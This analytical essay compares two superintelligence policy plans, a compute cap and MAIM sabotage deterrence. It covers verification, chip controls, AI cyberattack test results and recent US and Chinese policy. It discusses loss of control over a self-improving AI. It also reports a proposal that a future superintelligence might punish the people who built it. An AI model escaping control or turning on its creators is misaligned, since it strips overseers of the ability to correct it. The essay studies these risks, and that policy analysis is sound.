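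These comparisons only partly support MAIM. Both sides can recognise afterwards that a blackout happened or that an aircraft entered foreign airspace, but outsiders may see nothing change if AI systems go from doing half of a laboratory's research to doing nearly all of it.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough compute to train frontier models. Other governments could then see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond. But this would mean losing some benefits of advanced AI, and the United States and China would have to restrict an industry they are already building. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, but expect them to develop through inspections and continued talks.

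### Would sabotage lead to war?

A state threatened with sabotage can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that the risk of a nuclear response is worse than the risk of American dominance. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous, and most governments currently regard training AI as legitimate business.

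Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a much more fragile industry, with a few vulnerable supply chains and poor security at most laboratories. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Disabling one recursion might require disrupting a handful of sites, but preventing other companies from taking over the work could require attacking much of the industry. The case for MAIM depends on disabling the recursion being enough.

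They also deny that the saboteur would be the aggressor. They argue that a state seeking total dominance has already threatened everyone else, so sabotage is self-defence. They compare it with American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the example is weak evidence about sabotage between those two countries, which is the case that matters most.

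In his December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its government or its great-power status if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

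The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. That is two such failures for every three cases in which MAIM restrains the United States. These are one researcher's judgements, and some of the failures would stop short of war, but anyone who wants to encourage MAIM still has to weigh them against the successes.

### How close is the comparison with nuclear deterrence?

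Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack because the victim can still retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make this work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Cold War stability came from neither side being able to gain by striking first. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this logic, because each side must stay ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

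Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it works by disabling a project before completion, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. Anonymous sabotage can still ruin a training run. This deals with several of the seven conditions, but if MAIM works so differently from nuclear deterrence, the decades in which nuclear powers avoided nuclear war are not much evidence that it would keep the peace.

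*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and calls the concept "demonstrably false", arguing that it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. That conclusion does not hold under every set of assumptions. In the simple example above, a state does best to hold back if sabotage is reliable enough and its rival is sure to carry it out. The main difficulty is that neither government knows how likely sabotage is to be attempted or to succeed, and each may estimate those probabilities differently.

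Governments also show little sign of seeing their situation the way MAIM describes it. In April 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from using export controls. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese officials, according to most reports, saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

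### Better hackers and harder targets

AI is making cyberattacks easier. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In one round, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second network, which no model had beaten before. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

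Progress has been faster than the institute expected. The institute measures the difficulty of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten the revised trend.

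Better hacking should make sabotage more likely to succeed and let more countries attempt it. But the state closest to superintelligence may have the best AI for defending its data centres, so its project could become harder to disable just as rivals grow most alarmed. Tests on undefended networks can't show which effect would be larger.

Some RAND researchers want to make sabotage harder. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States disperses, conceals and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to survive the transition to AGI whether or not it gets there first.

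Under MAIM, the same protection could provoke an attack. If a state heavily fortified its project and refused inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that it was probably preparing a bid for dominance. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that a country could threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a large underground data centre. A government that buried its computers only to protect them would then give its rivals a reason to attack sooner.

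## Where do the two plans conflict, and could they be combined?

Aguirre wants governments to agree on a limit and then check that everyone keeps to it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an agreement would fail unless someone could use force to uphold it. Each paper argues against the other's method, though neither responds to the other directly.

### The case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would halt AI development at once or when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability such as hacking. They give two reasons. Armed forces want exactly those abilities, so a positive test would make them more eager to continue. And if neither side can check on the other, each will suspect secret work and continue its own. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

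"Superintelligence Strategy" also classes a pause as a "high control" policy and its own strategy as "medium control". A diagram comparing AI with nuclear weapons labels mutual disarmament unstable and mutual sabotage stable. It offers no further evidence for these labels, so the case depends on the two reasons.

The first reason applies less well to Aguirre's plan than to a halt triggered by tests. His cap would stop countries from building systems that don't exist yet, so no army would have to give up a weapon it already had. Armies might still want the systems it forbids. Aguirre replies that armies sometimes leave a technology alone, and notes that none has fielded cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. This is a weak example, because clones would take about two decades to grow up and might fight no better than other soldiers, while superintelligence could decide a war.

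The end of the Cold War is a better example. In Aguirre's account, the United States and the Soviet Union realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and large arms reductions followed. If leaders came to see the AI race the same way, each would prefer to stop as long as the other stopped too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side mainly needs proof that the other is keeping its word. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so proof isn't enough and cheating has to carry a penalty.

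Each country's incentive to cheat on a ban on superintelligence depends on whether its leaders believe they could control it. Leaders who are sure that the winner of a race would lose control have no reason to cheat. Leaders who see a fair chance of keeping control may still try, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect frightened officials to accept very high risks. The Cold War arms reductions also left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither had to stake its survival on the other's honesty. A country that kept to a ban on superintelligence while its rival cheated would have no such protection.

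The second reason, the lack of verification, is also a problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want several agreements to keep the standoff stable. Besides inspections, they want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

If inspectors could tell an intelligence recursion from ordinary customer service, they could probably also check a cap on compute, which mostly requires counting. The source "Superintelligence Strategy" cites for the absence of verification is titled "Verification methods for international AI agreements". Those methods may not be ready, but if so, MAIM's inspections aren't ready either.

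Agreements of this kind can also end without anyone cheating, because members can withdraw. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights, and "Superintelligence Strategy" offers it as a model for openness about AI. No other country used force to stop either withdrawal.

### The case against sabotage

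Aguirre describes four ways the race could end. In one, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, which is what would happen if states carried out MAIM's threats on a large scale. He argues that attacks would stop only when every side had lost either the ability to race or the ability to attack. He expects a catastrophic war in either case, because each side would believe its survival was at stake.

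This leaves out the outcome that MAIM is meant to produce, in which a state gives up after a limited attack or never makes a bid. Nuclear rivals have stepped back when close to war. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States removed its own from Turkey. Aguirre's argument is stronger for a state that has already decided it must not lose. If that state keeps its engineers and chip factories, it can begin again after each attack.

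Aguirre's own plan has a gap at the same point. Appendix B relies on export controls and the chips themselves. It includes no use of force and no response to a member that signs and later leaves.

Export controls would put the most pressure on countries that buy their chips. A country that makes its own chips could leave the controls out of them or appoint a governor that approves every request. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories. If the spending works, export controls will have less and less effect on China, one of the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

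In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a pause at some crucial threshold "would be great if we could pull it off", but that coordination is hard and the incentives make it harder. He is also unconvinced that MAIM is the default. For it to be, every contender would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously and would try to stop it, and that their attempt would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly judging that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz still wants governments to prepare the option.

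Aguirre's plan also depends on shared belief, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon has little reason to sign a treaty against it. The CAIS Action Fund calls "Superintelligence Strategy" the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. That claim is easier to defend for export controls and domestic chip-making, which governments already pursue, than for deterrence.

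### The plans side by side

| | "Keep the Future Human" | "Superintelligence Strategy" |
|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | Superintelligence, and AGI without a safety guarantee | Bids for strategic monopoly; release of model weights with expert virology skills |
| Who enforces it | National regulators and courts, then an international agency | Rival states, through the threat of sabotage |
| Role of chips | Enforce a cap on everyone | Keep computing power from terrorists and pariah states; strengthen the economy |
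| Role of liability | Central: strict, with personal liability for executives in serious cases | Limited: gives developers a reason to prevent misuse |
| Is "AGI" a useful term? | Yes, once defined by autonomy, generality and intelligence | No; specific dangerous abilities matter more |
| End state | Tool AI, with a later collective choice about going further | A slow recursion that several states supervise together |

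Both plans treat superintelligence as the greatest danger, which makes their disagreement over the word "AGI" less important. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks called superintelligence a useful notion because achieving it would plausibly be very destabilising. He also said that a model with dangerous biological skills would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower. Such a model would therefore be addressed mainly through nonproliferation rather than MAIM.

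A government could adopt both plans' liability rules. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. Aguirre's strict liability covers far more, including harm that an AI causes without any malicious user. He also wants licensing. Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments test safeguards, but they are wary of licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

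The two plans would use similar chip technology, but they need it to work with different levels of reliability. "Superintelligence Strategy" says its controls aren't meant to be perfect, only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That may be enough against terrorists, who would struggle to build a large cluster from the few chips that got through. The cap in "Keep the Future Human" would also apply to superpowers and needs much stricter enforcement, since a single hidden cluster could be enough to break it.

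Their policies on chip-making conflict more directly. "Superintelligence Strategy" urges countries to build their own chip factories. Aguirre says that checking compliance with his cap would require the cooperation of only a handful of companies, which is true because so few make advanced chips. The agreement would have to include the government of each new chip-making country. A US administration could subsidise factories at home and still negotiate a cap, but the cap would become harder to enforce if rivals also subsidised their own factories.

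The two plans also differ in how much proof of safety they demand. Aguirre wants developers of AGI to guarantee a limit on the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that complete assurance is possible and prefer several imperfect safeguards that cover for each other's weaknesses. They compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution, which takes constant adjustment and has no final solution. Imperfect safeguards are better suited to risks such as misuse, where developers can learn from failures, than to a recursion, where Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say a single loss of control could be permanent.

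Neither plan forbids superintelligence permanently. Aguirre allows that people might one day build AGI they can control, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He wants them to make that choice only with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a global discussion. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the standoff shouldn't last for decades. They hope that wealth from AI will improve relations between the great powers, which could then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

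"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes keeping the tolerated risk near Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a recursion. To show that a project met the limit, its supervisors would need something close to the guarantee that Aguirre demands.

### Could sabotage enforce an agreement?

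The most obvious way to combine the plans is to agree on a limit, inspect for breaches, and keep sabotage as a last resort. This is compatible with the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who object to treaties that have no force behind them. They suggest that limits on how chips connect could help prevent dangerous projects "outside of established agreements". Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that earlier red lines might be needed, and Aguirre's cap could be one of them.

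An agreement could make the threat of sabotage more effective. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 and a sabotaged one is worth −10. If rivals have a 50 percent chance of spotting the project in time and an 80 percent chance of then stopping it, sabotage works 40 percent of the time. The bid is then worth 56 on average, so a state that gets nothing for holding back will make it.

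Now suppose that inspections raise the chance of detection to 95 percent. Sabotage then works 76 percent of the time, and the value of the bid falls to about 16. The bid is still worth making, so inspections alone don't deter it. But if membership brings chips, trade and shared technology worth 30, which a cheat would lose, it becomes better to hold back. Without any threat of sabotage, the same benefits would not deter a bid worth 100. The figures are invented, but they show how an agreement and a threat could together deter a bid that neither would deter alone.

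Sabotage could also make the agreement harder to reach. An inspector who learns how a data centre works also learns how to disable it, so a government that expects attacks has a reason to keep inspectors out. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to ease this problem with AI inspectors that would read a developer's code on site and report little more than a verdict. Members would also have to decide who could declare a breach. A false alarm could still lead to an attack if each state judged its rivals, but if an international agency had to approve each attack, the accused state might block the decision or finish its project first.

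The agency could start by withholding the licences that chips need to keep running, and members could stop selling chips to the offender. Rivals could then use the joint off-switches that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes, and turn to covert sabotage only if these failed. This order would make sabotage rarer, but the earlier steps would do little against a state using its own chips without the agreed controls, which is the hardest case for both plans.

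Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the future superintelligence act as the enforcer instead. Governments, companies and the public would agree in advance on a statement that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. The statement would probably end up in the data used to train later systems. A superintelligence that broadly shared human values would then know that its creators had cheated, and might refuse to reward them or might punish them. Building one that didn't share those values would be foolish anyway.

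This threat is easy to make and could apply even to a secret project that inspectors hadn't found. It would do little to deter a government that expected its AI to obey orders and ignore everyone else's agreements. Manheim answers that even its creators couldn't trust such a system, but a government confident enough to cheat might not accept that. Aguirre would also object, because he thinks nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Manheim says the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally" but wouldn't be enough to ensure safety.

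### Which way has policy moved?

Aguirre's position has gained public support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

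The signatories interpret the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement is narrower than Aguirre's essay because its prohibition covers superintelligence but not AGI. It leaves open how governments would enforce the prohibition, so someone who favoured deterrence could support the same goal.

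The US government has begun to intervene in the release of models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for officials to see leading models before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

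Aguirre's plan also starts with the US executive acting on grounds of national security. The withdrawal shows that the executive can act against a leading company without waiting for a treaty. But Aguirre would restrict training, whereas these measures apply to release. A company could obey a rule on release and still use an unreleased model to automate its own research, which is how a recursion would probably begin.

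The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under it, six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outside auditors could help either plan, since both need someone to check what companies do with their chips. But to reassure China, the auditors would have to share their findings with people Beijing trusts.

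China's public language has also changed. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Aguirre's plan depends on Chinese leaders believing something like this, though an essay in a party journal doesn't commit them to a treaty. The same belief would give them a reason to sabotage an American project they thought was about to lose control of its AI.
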